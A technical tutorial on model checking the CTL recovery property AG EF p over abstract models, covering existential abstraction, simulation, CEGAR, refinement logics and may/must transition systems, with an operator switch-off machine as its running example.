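# Verifying "recovery always remains possible" (AG EF) on abstract models

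## What AG EF asserts and what an abstraction does to a model

A recovery property requires that a system can always get back to some good state. A chip that someone can always reset has such a property, and so does an AI system that its operators can always switch off. Computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for stating how a system can and must behave over time, expresses this requirement as AG EF p, which means that from every reachable state, some path leads to a state where p holds. Onderka and Ratschan (2024) use the term "recovery property" in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, while *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (2017) uses "resettability property".

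Engineers check formulas like this one by model checking, in which a program determines whether a mathematical model of the system satisfies the formula. Clarke and Emerson, and in a slightly different form Queille and Sifakis, first used CTL for this purpose, according to the textbook pages in the slides of Farzan (2020), *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*. The main obstacle is the number of states, which can exceed four billion for a controller with only 32 bits of memory. People therefore often check a smaller, abstract model and try to infer whether the result holds for the original. This inference needs care for AG EF p, because the formula combines a claim about all paths with a claim about some path.

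### Transition systems and a small example

A transition system consists of a set of states, the possible steps between them, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. One or more of the states are initial. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) also requires every state to have at least one step out of it, which is a common convention. Every path is then an infinite sequence of states, and a state that steps only to itself represents a system that has stopped for good.

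Take a machine with an override channel, meaning a line through which an operator can switch it off. It has four states:

- a1 and a2: the machine is running and the channel works (think of two phases of normal operation);
- b: the machine is running and the channel is broken;
- o: the machine is off.

The machine starts in a1, from which it can step to a2, b or o. From a2 it can step to a1 or o. States b and o each step only to themselves. The only basic fact, *off*, holds only in o. This is the no-repair variant, since a broken channel stays broken. The repair variant adds a step from b to a1 (somebody mends the channel), and the cut-off variant instead adds a step from b to o (somebody unplugs the machine). In both, b can still step to itself.

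### The operators

In CTL every temporal operator comes with a path quantifier, A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". Recovery properties and their near relatives need only a few combinations:

- EX φ: some next state satisfies φ. (AX φ: all next states do.)
- EF φ: some path from here reaches a state that satisfies φ, now or later.
- AF φ: every path from here reaches such a state.
- AG φ: φ holds here and in every state on every path from here.

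A transition system satisfies a formula when all its initial states do.

In the no-repair variant, EF *off* holds in o and in a1 and a2, which can both step directly to o, but it fails in b. AG EF *off* requires EF *off* to hold in every reachable state, and b is reachable, so AG EF *off* is false. In the repair variant, b can reach o through a1, and in the cut-off variant, b can step directly to o, so AG EF *off* is true in both.

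By the duality laws of CTL, listed in Katoen's *Computation Tree Logic* (2019), the negation of AG EF p is EF AG ¬p. So a recovery property fails exactly when the system can reach a trap, a state from which p never holds on any path. In the example, the trap is b.

### The fixpoint form

Katoen also gives expansion laws, which unfold an operator by one step. EF φ holds in a state if φ holds there or if EF φ holds in some next state. AG φ holds in a state if φ holds there and AG φ holds in all next states. Read as equations for sets of states, these laws do not quite pin the operators down. In the no-repair variant the equation for EF *off* has two solutions: {a1, a2, o}, and also the set of all four states. The second passes because b steps to itself, so that b counts as able to reach o on the ground that its successor (b again) can. To rule out this circular reasoning one takes the least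 solution, written μ. For AG the right choice is the greatest solution, written ν, since here going round in a circle forever without meeting a violation is just what the formula allows. Put together:

$$AG\,EF\,p \;=\; \nu Y.\,\big((\mu Z.\; p \lor EX\,Z)\;\land\; AX\,Y\big)$$

The greatest fixpoint stands outside and the least fixpoint inside.

The computation for the inner part, EF, starts from the empty set and adds states in rounds. The first round adds o, the second adds a1 and a2, and the third adds nothing. The computation for the outer part, AG, starts from all four states and removes states in rounds. The first round removes b, which is not in the inner set, the second removes a1, which has a step to b, and the third removes a2, which has a step to a1. Only o remains, so the formula is false of the system, whose initial state is a1. In the repair variant, the inner computation takes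 one more round and also adds b, which can reach o through a1. The outer computation then removes nothing.

The inner set does not depend on Y, so evaluating the formula on a small model takes little computation. A model checker first finds the states that can reach p, then checks whether any reachable state lies outside that set.

### A landing gear that will not come down

Onderka and Ratschan motivate the property with a small controller for retracting aircraft landing gear. Its state has three bits. The most significant bit (*msb*) is 0 when the gear is extended and 1 when it is retracted. The pilot's lever supplies one bit of input, which the controller should follow, with some delay allowed.

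Suppose that the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is up. When power returns, the controller restarts in state 000 with the lever still set to "retract". The controller goes through 011 and 111, and from then on the pilot can no longer extend the gear with the lever. Onderka and Ratschan point out that the fault never appears in normal operation, so testing can easily miss it. The formula AG EF ¬*msb*, "from every reachable state the gear can still come down", is false for this controller. They prove its negation, EF AG *msb*, by showing that state 101 has *msb* = 1 and steps only to itself, and that the controller can reach 101 from 000.

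Switching the controller off and on again would free it, as they note, but their model has no such step. The restart state 000 counts as "extended", so if every state had a restart step to 000, every state would be one step from ¬*msb* and the formula would be true. Whether a recovery property holds always depends on which steps the modeller included, and adding steps can make it hold for reasons that don't help in flight.

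The controller is a teaching example based on a real program for calibrating an oscillator, in which the two authors' tool found a fault of the same kind. The program sets an 8-bit output by binary search, trying each bit at 1 and changing it to 0 if the frequency is too high. After the last bit, it leaves the loop without writing the corrected value, so the lowest output bit stays at 1 and the program can never return to the start of its main loop with output zero. The harm is slight and would likely go unnoticed, because the device behaves as though it had seven bits of precision instead of eight.

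### Possible, inevitable, and who chooses

AG EF p is easily confused with AG AF p, which means that from every reachable state, *every* path eventually reaches a state where p holds. Katoen shows that this is equivalent to p holding infinitely often on every path. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, draws the same contrast between a system that must return to a given state and one that can.

| Variant | Steps out of b | EF *off* holds in | AG EF *off* | AG AF *off* |
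|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-repair | b | a1, a2, o | false | false |
| Repair | b, a1 | all states | true | false |
| Cut-off | b, o | all states | true | false |

AG AF *off* fails in all three variants because the machine can alternate between a1 and a2 forever. A shutdown requirement should allow this, since users want to be able to turn the machine off, not to have it inevitably turn itself off.

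AG EF *p* asserts that a path to *p* exists from every reachable state, but it doesn't specify who or what picks that path. Farzan's slides give a textbook example with two vending machines. The first takes a coin and then nondeterministically dispenses soda or beer. The second takes a coin and then nondeterministically blocks one of its two buttons. AG EF *soda* is true of both machines, even though no customer of either can make sure of getting a soda.

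The same two vending machines show why CTL is needed here. The older alternative, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes one path at a time, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its paths do. Whether a path satisfies the formula depends only on its trace, the sequence of labels along it. Both machines produce the same traces, in which payment is followed by soda or beer, over and over, so they satisfy exactly the same linear-time properties. But they differ in their branching, because after a payment both drinks are still possible in the first machine but not in the second.

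The three variants of the running example have the same traces. Each variant can run for any number of steps (at least one) and then stay off forever, or it can run forever, and no other traces are possible. Every LTL formula about *off* therefore has the same truth value in all three. AG EF *off* is false in the first variant and true in the other two, so no LTL formula can express it.

Katoen reaches this conclusion in another way. Suppose some LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF p, and both hold of a system in which a state s, where p is false, can only loop or step to a state t, where p is true. If t is deleted, every remaining path was already a path of the original system, so the LTL formula still holds, because it is a claim about all paths. But s can no longer reach a state where p is true, so AG EF p fails, which contradicts the assumed equivalence. The argument also shows that removing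 behaviour from a system can break a recovery property.

CTL is not the stronger logic overall. Kfoury (2018) writes in *Model-Checking* that LTL cannot express possibility properties and CTL cannot express fairness properties. The LTL formula for "from some point on, always a" has no CTL equivalent. To compare the two logics, Emerson and Halpern defined a common extension, CTL\*, in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*.

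### Abstraction as grouping

An abstraction groups the states of the detailed, concrete model into sets and treats each set as one abstract state. Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* describes two common ways to choose the groups. Hardware engineers often keep some variables visible and hide the rest, so concrete states that agree on the visible variables are grouped together. Software engineers usually pick a few conditions, such as "v > 5", and group states by which ones hold. Either way, the abstract model can be far smaller than the concrete one, and it can be finite when the concrete one is infinite. In practice, tools compute the abstract model directly from the program text or circuit description, because the concrete model would not fit into memory.

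Once the groups are fixed, the standard construction is existential abstraction. An abstract state is initial if it contains an initial concrete state. There is an abstract step from one group to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a step to at least one in the second. If all states in a group agree on the basic facts, the group inherits their labels. (If they disagree, as when someone merges the landing-gear states 010 and 110, the label becomes unknown.)

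The result is an over-approximation, an abstract model that contains every concrete behaviour and perhaps more. Grumberg illustrates the extra behaviour with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Grouping green and yellow as "go" turns the concrete step from green to yellow into a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. AG AF *red* is therefore true of the real light but false of the abstract one. A model with more steps than the construction requires is still an over-approximation, and adding extra steps is sometimes easier than working out exactly which ones belong.

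An under-approximation errs in the opposite direction. It contains only behaviour that the concrete system has, and perhaps not all of it.

A method is sound if every definite verdict (true or false) it returns on the abstract model also holds for the concrete one. It may also return "unknown", which is never wrong. Reading "true" off an over-approximation is sound for formulas that quantify only over all paths, because the concrete paths are among those checked. It can be unsound for formulas that claim some path exists, because that path may use a step that the grouping added. Piribauer and Zschuppe illustrate this with a counter x that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The formula "some three steps lead to x = 0" is true at the start in a coarse abstraction but false in a finer abstraction of the same counter.

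The machine with the override channel has two natural groupings. The two-state grouping {a1, a2, b}, {o} keeps only the difference between running and off. Its existential abstraction has three steps, from the running group to itself, from the running group to {o}, and from {o} to itself. This graph is the same for the no-repair, repair and cut-off variants, so any procedure that uses only the graph must return the same verdict for all three, although AG EF *off* is false in the first and true in the others. The grouping adds no new trace in any variant, but it lets the abstract machine always reach off from the group that contains b, even though the concrete no-repair machine can never reach off from b.

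The three-state grouping {a1, a2}, {b}, {o} gives the broken channel its own state. In the no-repair variant, {a1, a2} can step to itself, to {b} and to {o}, while {b} and {o} can step only to themselves. The repair variant adds a step from {b} to {a1, a2}, and the cut-off variant adds one from {b} to {o}, so the three graphs now differ. The abstract graph still loses some detail, because its arrows from {a1, a2} to {b} and to {o} look the same even though both a1 and a2 can step to o and only a1 can step to b.

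## Checking what a one-sided abstraction can prove

An over-approximation or an under-approximation alone is enough to prove many formulas, but not AG EF p. Checking AG EF p on either kind of model can give a wrong "true" or a wrong "false".

### Simulation

The usual way to compare the behaviour of two models is simulation, a relation that gives each state of one system at least one partner in the other. Grumberg, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, sets three conditions:

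- each initial state of the smaller system has a partner among the initial states of the larger one;
- partners carry the same labels;
- if ŝ is a partner of s, and s can step to t, then ŝ can step to some partner of t.

"Smaller" and "larger" refer to behaviour here. The larger system can match every path of the smaller one label for label and may have additional paths, though it often has far fewer states.

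An existential abstraction is always larger than its concrete model in this sense, provided all states in a group agree on the basic facts. Each concrete state's partner is its group. The third condition holds because a single concrete step from s to t is enough to create an abstract step from s's group to t's group.

Whether a formula's truth carries over from one system to the other depends on its path quantifiers. ACTL and ECTL are fragments of CTL in which negation applies only to basic facts. ACTL formulas use only "all paths", and ECTL formulas use only "some path". If ŝ is a partner of s, every ACTL formula true in ŝ is also true in s, and every ECTL formula true in s is also true in ŝ.

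The ECTL half follows from the ACTL half. Suppose an ECTL formula is true in s but false in ŝ. Its negation is equivalent to an ACTL formula, which is true in ŝ. That ACTL formula is therefore also true in s, which contradicts the assumption that the original formula is true in s.

If an ACTL formula is true of an over-approximation, it is also true of the concrete model. For example, "once off, the machine stays off" is the ACTL formula AG(¬*off* ∨ AG *off*), which is true of the two-state abstraction of the override machine. The no-repair, repair and cut-off variants all share this abstraction, so checking it once proves the formula for all three.

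If an ECTL formula is true of an under-approximation, it is also true of the concrete system. To build an under-approximation, Grumberg keeps an abstract step only if every concrete state in the starting group has a step into the target group. In the three-state grouping of the no-repair variant, {a1, a2} keeps its step to {o} because a1 and a2 can both step to o. EF *off* is therefore true of this model and of the concrete machine.

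### Where the proof breaks for AG EF

The proof of the ACTL half is an induction on the structure of the formula. Suppose ŝ is a partner of s and a formula is true in ŝ. If the formula is a basic fact or the negation of one, it is true in s because the labels agree. The cases for "and" and "or" are immediate. For AX φ, take any step from s to a state t. By the third condition, ŝ can step to some partner of t. Since AX φ is true in ŝ, φ is true in that partner, so by the induction hypothesis φ is true in t. This works for every t, so AX φ is true in s. AG and AF need the same argument for whole paths.

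If EX φ is true in ŝ, then ŝ can step to some state t̂ where φ is true. To continue, the proof needs a step from s to some state that has t̂ as a partner. The definition doesn't guarantee that such a step exists, because the third condition turns steps of s into steps of ŝ, not the other way round.

For AG EF p, the argument holds for the AG part, because every reachable concrete state has a reachable abstract partner where EF p is true. It fails for the EF part, because the fixpoint form of EF p, μZ.(p ∨ EX Z), uses EX in every round.

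The fixpoint form also shows why the error can go in either direction. Adding steps to a model can only shrink the set of states that satisfy AX Y and can only enlarge the set that satisfy EX Z. Extra steps therefore make AG harder to satisfy and EF easier, and missing steps do the reverse. Since AG EF p contains both operators, adding steps alone can make it change from true to false or from false to true, and so can removing steps alone.

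If the third condition must hold in both directions, the relation is a bisimulation and preserves all of CTL, including AG EF. However, Grumberg notes that bisimulation usually reduces the model's size less.

### Four wrong verdicts

In the no-repair variant, AG EF *off* is false because b is a trap. If we check the formula on the two-state grouping and keep every possible step, it comes out true, because both abstract states can reach *off*. The error is in the EF part, where the grouping treats the step that a1 and a2 can take to o as a way out of b too.

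Giving b its own group removes that error, but it doesn't help if the model then keeps only guaranteed steps. In the three-state grouping, {a1, a2} keeps its step to itself, since a1 can step to a2 and a2 to a1, and it keeps its step to {o}. It loses its step to {b} because a2 cannot take it, so the abstract machine can never break its channel. AG then covers only {a1, a2} and {o}, both of which can reach *off*, and the formula is again true on the model. This time every path that EF relies on is real, but AG misses the trap because the model cannot reach {b}.

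The opposite error is a false alarm. It occurs in a sealed variant of the machine, which starts in a2 and from there can only stay in a2 or step to o. States a1 and b keep their steps from the no-repair variant. Only a2 and o are reachable, so AG EF *off* is true. In the three-state grouping, however, a1 shares a group with a2, and its step to b produces an abstract step from {a1, a2} to {b}. The abstract machine can therefore enter the trap, which makes the formula false there.

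Unreachable states like a1 arise in practice because tools compute an abstraction from the program text, which covers combinations of values that never occur when the program runs. Here the resulting graph is identical to that of the no-repair variant under the same grouping, so no procedure that uses only the graph can give the correct answer for both machines.

An under-approximation can also raise a false alarm. AG EF *off* is true in the repair variant, but suppose we keep only the guaranteed steps of the two-state grouping. The running group loses its step to {o} because b has no direct step to o. Only the group's step to itself remains, so the formula evaluates to false.

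| Steps kept | Grouping | Variant | Abstract verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all possible | two-state | no-repair | true | false |
| all possible | three-state | sealed | false | true |
| guaranteed only | three-state | no-repair | true | false |
| guaranteed only | two-state | repair | false | true |

So neither verdict from either kind of model settles AG EF p by itself.

Both kinds of model still provide usable information. If an over-approximation has a trap, no concrete state in that trap can reach p, because any concrete path to p would have a corresponding abstract path. However, the concrete system may never reach those states. In an under-approximation, the path into an apparent trap is real, but the model may omit the steps that lead out. This suggests using possible steps for AG and guaranteed steps for EF, which requires a model with both kinds of step.

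Imprecision also does more harm here than it does for ACTL. Grumberg describes a shortcut that saves work by splitting the formula for the program's steps into parts and checking each part separately. Different pairs of concrete states may then satisfy different parts, which adds steps that the exact construction would leave out. For an ACTL formula, such a step can at worst cause another false alarm, but for AG EF *off* a single one can hide a fault. AG EF *off* is correctly false on the three-state existential abstraction of the no-repair variant, but it becomes true if an imprecise construction adds a step from {b} to {o}.

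### A test for any formula

You can find out what a one-sided abstraction can prove about a formula by rewriting the formula until every negation stands directly in front of a basic fact, then checking which path quantifiers are left. An implication φ → ψ first becomes ¬φ ∨ ψ. Negations then move inwards by the duality laws. For example, ¬AG φ becomes EF ¬φ, ¬EF φ becomes AG ¬φ, and ¬AX φ becomes EX ¬φ.

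After negations are pushed inward to the atomic propositions, the remaining path quantifiers determine which results carry over to the concrete model. If only A remains, a "true" from an over-approximation and a "false" from an under-approximation carry over. If only E remains, a "true" from an under-approximation and a "false" from an over-approximation carry over. If both remain, the preservation theorems don't apply to the formula as a whole.

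| Formula | After rewriting | Quantifiers left |
|---|---|---|
| AG ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂) | unchanged in its quantifiers | A |
| AG(*request* → AF *grant*) | AG(¬*request* ∨ AF *grant*) | A |
| EF *request* | unchanged | E |
| AG(EF p → q) | AG(AG ¬p ∨ q) | A |
| AG ¬AG ¬p | AG EF p | A and E |

The first three formulas are among Grumberg's examples. They express that two processes are never in their critical sections together, that every request eventually gets a grant, and that a request can occur at all. The last two show why the rewriting has to come first. AG(EF p → q) looks mixed but is an ACTL formula. AG ¬AG ¬p is a recovery property even though it contains no E. Checking the negation of a recovery property instead doesn't help, because EF AG ¬p is also mixed.

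The test is conservative, so it can reject a formula that has an equivalent in ACTL or ECTL. For example, it rejects AX p ∨ EX p, which is equivalent to EX p in a system where every state has a successor. AG EF p has no such equivalent, as the wrong verdicts on the no-repair variant show. If AG EF *off* were equivalent to an ACTL formula, its "true" on the two-state over-approximation would have carried over to the concrete machine. The same would hold for an ECTL formula and the "true" on the three-state under-approximation.

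### Why CEGAR does not cover AG EF

When a coarse model raises a false alarm, engineers usually respond with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The paper that introduced it under this name, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), reports experiments that include a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). The method starts from a coarse existential abstraction and repeats three steps:

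1. Check the formula on the abstract model. If it is true, stop and report "true".
2. Otherwise take the counterexample and try to replay it on the concrete model. If that works, stop and report "false".
3. If the replay fails, split an abstract state so that this counterexample disappears, and start again.

The replay starts with the set of concrete initial states in the first group of the abstract path, then computes which states in the second group they can step to, and so on. In Grumberg's example, a single variable ranges from 1 to 12 and the abstract path goes through four groups. The replay gives {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then {9}, and then the empty set. State 9 is a dead end, and the abstract path continued only because some other state in the third group has a step into the fourth. The refinement puts 9 and that other state into different groups.

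The method works on the sealed variant of the override machine, even for AG EF *off*. In the three-state grouping, the counterexample is the step from {a1, a2} to {b}. The replay starts with {a2}, which has no step into {b}, so the refinement separates a2 from a1. The trap is then unreachable, and the verdict correctly changes to "true".

On the no-repair variant, starting from the two-state grouping, the method fails at the first check. The check returns "true", so there is no counterexample to replay and no reason to refine, and the method stops. Stopping here would be justified for an ACTL formula, because a "true" from an over-approximation carries over to the concrete model, but it isn't justified for a recovery property.

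A "false" result from the method is more reliable than a "true" one. If the abstract path to a trap replays on the concrete model, the violation is real, because no concrete state inside the trap can reach recovery. So CEGAR with existential abstraction can find violations of a recovery property, but it can't prove that there are none.

A path alone also can't refute AG EF p, because the counterexample must include evidence that no continuation from some reachable state reaches p. Most model checkers return a finite path or a path that ends in a loop, and Grumberg's correctness theorem for the refinement procedure covers only formulas in the universal fragment with counterexamples of those two kinds. *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) showed that the general form of a counterexample for ACTL is a tree. *Rich Counter-Examples* (2012) extends these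 trees to a branching-time logic with named actions and annotates each state with the part of the negated property that it satisfies. These annotations make a violation easier to understand, but they don't make a "true" from an over-approximation trustworthy.

*Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) also handles only universal formulas. It translates each formula into a program that returns exactly the states violating it, then analyses that program with abstractions more general than groupings. It pairs the over-approximation with an under-approximation to tell real alarms from false ones. Baldan and colleagues expect the existential case to be easy to develop as a mirror image, and leave combining the two cases to future work.

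### How verdicts change as an abstraction gets finer

If refinement made the verdict on a mixed formula converge in some recognisable way, a "true" would deserve some trust after enough refinement. Piribauer and Zschuppe study whether any general laws govern how verdicts change under refinement. They add two operators to CTL, "in some refinement" and "in every refinement", and ask which statements built from these hold for all CTL formulas one inserts. The resulting sets of laws are modal logics, because the two operators act as "possibly" and "necessarily".

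Every model counts as a refinement of itself, and a refinement of a refinement is also a refinement. These two facts give the laws of the modal logic S4. If all the models are finite abstractions of one fixed system, any two of them have a common refinement. So if a formula is true in some refinement and stays true under all further refinement, every other refinement can be refined further to a model where the formula is true. Adding this law to S4 gives S4.2.

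Piribauer and Zschuppe prove that the laws of S4.2 hold for the finite abstractions of every system, and that for some system no other laws hold. The laws of S4.2 depend only on how refinements fit together, and they would hold for any property. In general, therefore, knowing that a property is expressible in CTL gives a refinement method no additional laws to use.

The proof that no other law holds uses formulas whose truth value refinement can control. A *button* is a formula that refinement can always make true and that then stays true. A *switch* is a formula that refinement can always make true and always make false again.

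The buttons are formulas about an infinite system in which chains of a-states, of every length from two upwards, lead from a start state to a final state f. One button is EX AX(a ∧ AX f), which becomes true once some chain of length two no longer shares abstract states with chains of other lengths. Although the formula mixes E with A, it then stays true, because further splitting cannot merge the chains again.

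The switches need infinitely many groups of chains, with infinitely many chains in each. A switch is on when some group contains exactly one chain that the abstraction has isolated. A finite abstraction always leaves an infinite part of the system merged, so a further refinement can always turn the switch on or off. The truth value of such a formula in one finite abstraction, however fine, therefore doesn't determine its value in the next.

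If infinite abstractions are also allowed, the concrete system is itself one of the refinements, and it cannot be split further. This adds the law that if every refinement can be refined further to a model where a formula is true, then some refinement makes it true and keeps it true under all further refinement. The resulting logic is S4.2.1, and Piribauer and Zschuppe again find a system for which no other laws hold. In their proof, the switches work only until a certain button becomes true.

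The common-refinement law fails for the class of all transition systems, where no fixed concrete system lies behind the abstractions. One refinement can make a state labelled a unreachable while another makes a state labelled b unreachable, and no later model can refine both. The exact logic for this class is still an open question.

Piribauer and Zschuppe call their results negative "to some degree", but draw some practical rules from them. If one refinement makes a property permanently true and another does the same for a second property, then some common refinement makes both permanently true. Someone who needs to verify two recovery properties of the same system can therefore work on a separate abstraction for each.

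The verdict on AG EF p can also change back and forth during refinement. In the sealed variant, AG EF *off* is true in the two-state grouping, false in the three-state grouping, and true again once a1 and a2 are separate. If a machine has n such unreachable faults, each with its own way in, the verdict can flip 2n times when refinement deals with them one by one.

If refinement only splits the groups of a fixed system further, however, any finite grouping can be refined until the verdict on a recovery property no longer changes, so the property is not a switch. Splitting each group into reachable and unreachable states, and then by whether a state can reach p, produces at most four times as many groups. Abstract steps from a group of reachable states then lead only to groups of reachable states, and steps from a group of traps (states that cannot reach p) lead only to groups of traps. The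 abstract verdict on AG EF p therefore equals the concrete one, and no further splitting can change it. But making these splits requires knowing which concrete states are reachable and which are traps, and people use abstraction to avoid computing that.

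## Building a model with may and must transitions

To check AG EF p on an abstract model, we need the system's possible steps for the AG part and its guaranteed steps for the EF part. In *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan showed how to compute a model with both kinds of step from a program's text. One of their motivating examples is the recovery property that, whatever the inputs, the user should still have some way to restart the service.

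### May, must and unknown

Let a and a′ be abstract states, each standing for a non-empty set of concrete states. There is a may transition from a to a′ if at least one concrete state in a has a step into a′. There is a must transition if every concrete state in a has such a step. In symbols, only the first quantifier differs:

$$a \xrightarrow{\;may\;} a' \iff \exists c \in a\;\; \exists c' \in a' :\; c \to c'$$

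$$a \xrightarrow{\;must\;} a' \iff \forall c \in a\;\; \exists c' \in a' :\; c \to c'$$

The may transitions are the steps of the existential abstraction, and the must transitions are the guaranteed steps that Grumberg keeps in an under-approximation. Since the groups are non-empty, every must transition is also a may transition. The rest are may-only transitions, which some of the represented states can take and others cannot.

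A must transition doesn't require all the represented states to step to the same state. In the no-repair variant of the override machine, the group {a1, a2, b} has a must transition to itself because a1 can step to a2, a2 can step to a1, and b can step to b. This guarantees that the machine can stay in the group, but not that it can move between the working and the broken channel.

Must transitions can be chained. If a has a must transition to a′, and a′ has one to a″, then every concrete state in a has a real path through a′ into a″. May transitions can't always be chained, because the concrete states in a′ reachable from a might not be the ones with transitions into a″.

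Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* treats labels similarly. A basic fact is true in an abstract state if it holds in every concrete state that the abstract state represents, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. For a recovery property, it makes sense to choose groups in which p is never unknown. Both groupings of the override machine meet this condition because o always has its own group.

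### Why the definite verdicts carry over

An ordinary simulation has a condition for the steps of the concrete model only. A model with two kinds of transition needs a condition in each direction. Write ŝ for an abstract partner of the concrete state s. The concrete model refines the abstract one if we can choose partners such that:

- every fact that is true or false in ŝ has the same value in s;
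- if s can step to t, then ŝ has a may transition to some partner of t (the may condition);
- if ŝ has a must transition to t̂, then s can step to some state that has t̂ as a partner (the must condition).

Each initial state of either model must also have an initial partner in the other. Godefroid calls this relation the completeness preorder, and other authors call it refinement or mixed simulation. A model built by grouping always satisfies it, with each concrete state's group as its partner.

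Under these conditions, every formula that is true in ŝ is true in s, and every formula that is false in ŝ is false in s. This holds for all of CTL and for the mu-calculus, a more expressive logic that combines "next" operators with least and greatest fixpoints.

The proof for ordinary simulation failed at EX because an abstract step might have no concrete counterpart. Here EX φ counts as true in ŝ only if ŝ has a must transition to some t̂ where φ is true. The must condition gives a step from s to a state t that has t̂ as a partner. By the induction hypothesis, φ is true in t, so EX φ is true in s.

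AX φ counts as true in ŝ if φ is true after every may transition from ŝ. The argument for ordinary simulation still applies, because every transition from s has a matching may transition from ŝ.

For "false" to carry over, the two conditions swap roles. AX φ is false in ŝ if some must transition leads to a state where φ is false, and EX φ is false in ŝ if every may transition leads to such a state. AG EF p has AX in its outer fixpoint and EX in its inner one, so proving it and refuting it each require both conditions.

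Godefroid cites a converse for finite models, which shows that the conditions are no stronger than necessary. If every definite verdict in ŝ on formulas built from "next" operators also holds in s, then s and ŝ satisfy the conditions. The conditions also include the older relations as extreme cases. If the abstract model has no must transitions, the must condition holds trivially and what remains, apart from the labels, is simulation. If every may transition is a must transition and no label is unknown, the relation is bisimulation.

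### Four formalisms and what each adds

Larsen and Thomsen introduced modal transition systems in 1988 to specify systems partially. A must transition represents behaviour that every implementation has to offer, and a may-only transition represents behaviour that an implementation can offer or omit. Each transition is labelled with an action, but the states have no labels. A must transition therefore guarantees that every state represented by the source can take the same action into the target. This is useful if it matters whether the machine stops because the operator threw the switch or for some other reason.

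In the 1990s Dams, Gerth and Grumberg developed mixed transition systems for abstracting programs. These systems drop the rule that every must transition is also a may transition. Godefroid credits this line of work with pioneering abstraction for both claims about all paths and claims about some path.

Dropping the rule that every must transition needs a matching may transition can be useful when abstract states overlap. Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms*, describe a system that moves from any positive x to −1. Suppose one abstract state represents "x ≤ 0" and a narrower one represents "x ≤ 0 and odd". From "x > 0", a may transition to the narrower state covers everything the system can do. A must transition to the wider state is also correct, but adding a matching may transition would allow even values of x that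 the system never reaches.

However, a mixed transition system can be inconsistent. If a state has a must transition but no may transitions, "some next state exists" is both true and false there, and no concrete system refines the model. Wei and colleagues show that even the old rule doesn't exclude every inconsistency when abstract states overlap. In their example, "x > 0" has a must transition to the odd numbers below zero, while "x > 0 and odd" has no may transition to anything below zero. The value 1 belongs to both states, so no concrete system with these abstract states can satisfy both requirements. Neither problem arises if the abstract states are disjoint and the transitions are computed from an actual system.

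In 1999, Bruns and Godefroid put the uncertainty in the labels instead of the transitions. Their partial Kripke structures have only one kind of transition, but label each basic fact as true, false or unknown in each state. Huth, Jagadeesan and Schmidt combined the two ideas in 2001 in Kripke modal transition systems, which have three-valued labels and both may and must transitions. Every must transition is also a may transition. The models of the override machine are Kripke modal transition systems.

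### Which formalisms can express the same things

Two formalisms are equally expressive if, for every model in one, the other has a model with the same set of concrete refinements. Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models*, prove that modal transition systems, partial Kripke structures and Kripke modal transition systems are equally expressive in this sense. They do it with three translations, which together lead from any of the formalisms to any other:

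- From partial Kripke structures to modal transition systems: add one new state, and turn each basic fact into an action that leads there. If the fact is true, the step is a must transition; if it is unknown, a may-only transition; if it is false, there is no step.
- From modal to Kripke modal transition systems: store in each state the name of the action that led into it, as a label.
- From Kripke modal transition systems to partial Kripke structures: make a "must" copy and a "may" copy of each state, with an extra fact that is true in the "must" copy and unknown in the "may" copy. A may-only transition leads to the "may" copy, so the uncertainty about the step becomes uncertainty about a label.

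The simple version of the last translation preserves all verdicts if the formula is translated to match, but it does not always preserve the refinement relation between two models. Godefroid and Jagadeesan give a more elaborate version that preserves both. For a fixed set of actions and facts, the translated models grow only linearly, so a modeller can choose whichever formalism is convenient. Kripke modal transition systems suit predicate abstraction, where both a label and the outcome of an if-statement can be uncertain. Mixed transition systems are more expressive than all three formalisms because they can also describe contradictory models.

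Wei and colleagues find that Kripke modal transition systems, mixed transition systems and models with hyper-must transitions (guaranteed steps into a *set* of abstract states) are equally expressive. They fix in advance which concrete states each abstract state represents, and count only the refinements that respect this choice. Godefroid and Jagadeesan instead leave the refinement relation open. Gazda and Willemse (2012), in *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction*, show that these two notions of expressiveness give different results. When the relation is left open, models with hyper-must transitions are strictly more expressive than Kripke modal transition systems.

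The counterexample has two abstract states, s and q. In s, the fact a is true and there is a guaranteed step to either s or q. In q, a is false and there are no further steps. This model fits a concrete system that loops forever with a true, and another that takes one step and stops with a false. An ordinary must transition has a single target, so choosing either s or q would exclude one of these systems.

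Wei and colleagues' translation avoids this problem by adding a third abstract state that represents everything in s and q together. This works if the meaning of the states is fixed, but otherwise the new state also allows a system that stops while a is still true, which the original model rules out.

For someone who groups the states of a known system, the fixed meaning is the relevant one, and under it models with only may and must transitions are as expressive as models that also have hyper-must transitions. But translating away the hyper-must transitions may require extra abstract states, and it can also lose definite verdicts. Wei and colleagues find that some formulas with a definite verdict on the original model come out unknown on its translation when they are evaluated there in the usual way.

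### Computing the transitions from a program

The definitions quantify over all the concrete states in a group, and there may be infinitely many. Tools therefore hand the work to a theorem prover, a program that tries to decide whether a logical condition can be satisfied. In the procedure of Godefroid and colleagues, the user first chooses some predicates, i.e. conditions on the program's variables. Each consistent combination of true and false predicates is one abstract state. For each program statement and each pair of abstract states a and a′, the prover then gets two questions:

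1. May: can a state in a have some successor in a′? If this is satisfiable, add a may transition.
2. Must: can a state in a have all its successors outside a′? If this is *un*satisfiable, add a must transition.

The statement x = x + 1, where x is an integer, can be abstracted with the predicates "x > 0" and "x is odd". The statement and both predicates appear in the test programs of Wei and colleagues. The two predicates give four abstract states, and so sixteen ordered pairs of states.

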